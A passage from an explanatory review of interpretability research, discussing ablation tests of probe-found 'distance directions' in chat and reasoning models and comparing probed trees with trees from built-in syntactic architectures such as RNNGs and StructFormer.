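In the chat model, removing the distance directions did over five times as much damage as removing random ones. In the reasoning model, which solved 91% of the problems before the removals, the difference was less than three percentage points, or about 20 lost answers compared with 10. Removing both sets of directions did slightly less damage than removing the distance directions alone, which suggests that differences of about one point mean little.

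The chat model's large drop doesn't mean it represents hierarchy better. The distance probe's correlation with the step graph was 0.26 in the chat model and 0.29 in the reasoning model, so it explained less than a tenth of the variation in either. Dawes and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the chat model is more fragile, since random removals also harmed it more. Alternatively, the probe may have found the order of the steps. The chat model's steps depend on the step just before them more often than the reasoning model's do, which makes distance in the graph more like distance in the text. A control probe for a step's position would help separate order from hierarchy.

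A third test gave mixed results. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 33 of 82 problems about finding the common ancestor of two points in a tree. Removing the distance directions made it fail 16 of those 33, compared with 9 for random directions, but it also solved 16 problems it had previously got wrong, so its total stayed at 33. These directions evidently affect the answers, unlike the probe directions in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose removal did no more harm than removing random ones. But the unchanged total makes it harder to say that the model needs them to find the right answer.

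### Reading a built-in tree or a probed one

A built-in tree is much easier to read than one recovered from an ordinary language model. An RNNG produces its parse along with the sentence, so nobody has to train a probe or decide which layer to examine. A structural probe must be trained on a treebank and may misrepresent the model, as it does with *The mouse by the cat moves*. The forget gates of an ordinary LSTM also yield a tree without a probe, but extracting it still requires a parser that has its own biases.

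Because the probe is trained on annotated trees, it also tests for the annotators' preferred analysis. Distances don't specify which of two linked words is the head, so a model can differ from the annotators on that point. But if a model had a consistent grammar quite unlike the treebank's, the probe would probably get a low score. A network that induces its own tree could reveal such a grammar, if the tree was stable and the network used it.

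Probes have the advantage of working on the models people already have. The largest networks trained with brackets in Wang and colleagues' comparison had a billion parameters, while researchers have applied DISCOVER and H-Probes to models with 14 billion or more. The parse from a smaller network with a different design reveals little about how a widely used model reached its answer. Switching to a more readable network can also mean worse performance, as with Transformer Grammars, whose forced summaries made them worse at writing.

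Researchers who find a tree with a probe still have to show that the model uses it, and they may have to do the same for a built-in tree. StructFormer learned bracket languages almost perfectly while its parse contained almost no information about them. Less proof is needed when the architecture forces information through the tree, as in the stack-only RNNG. For ordinary models, the most convincing evidence so far is the edit that moves *clever* from the doctor to the lawyer, though it concerns a word's role and not a whole tree.
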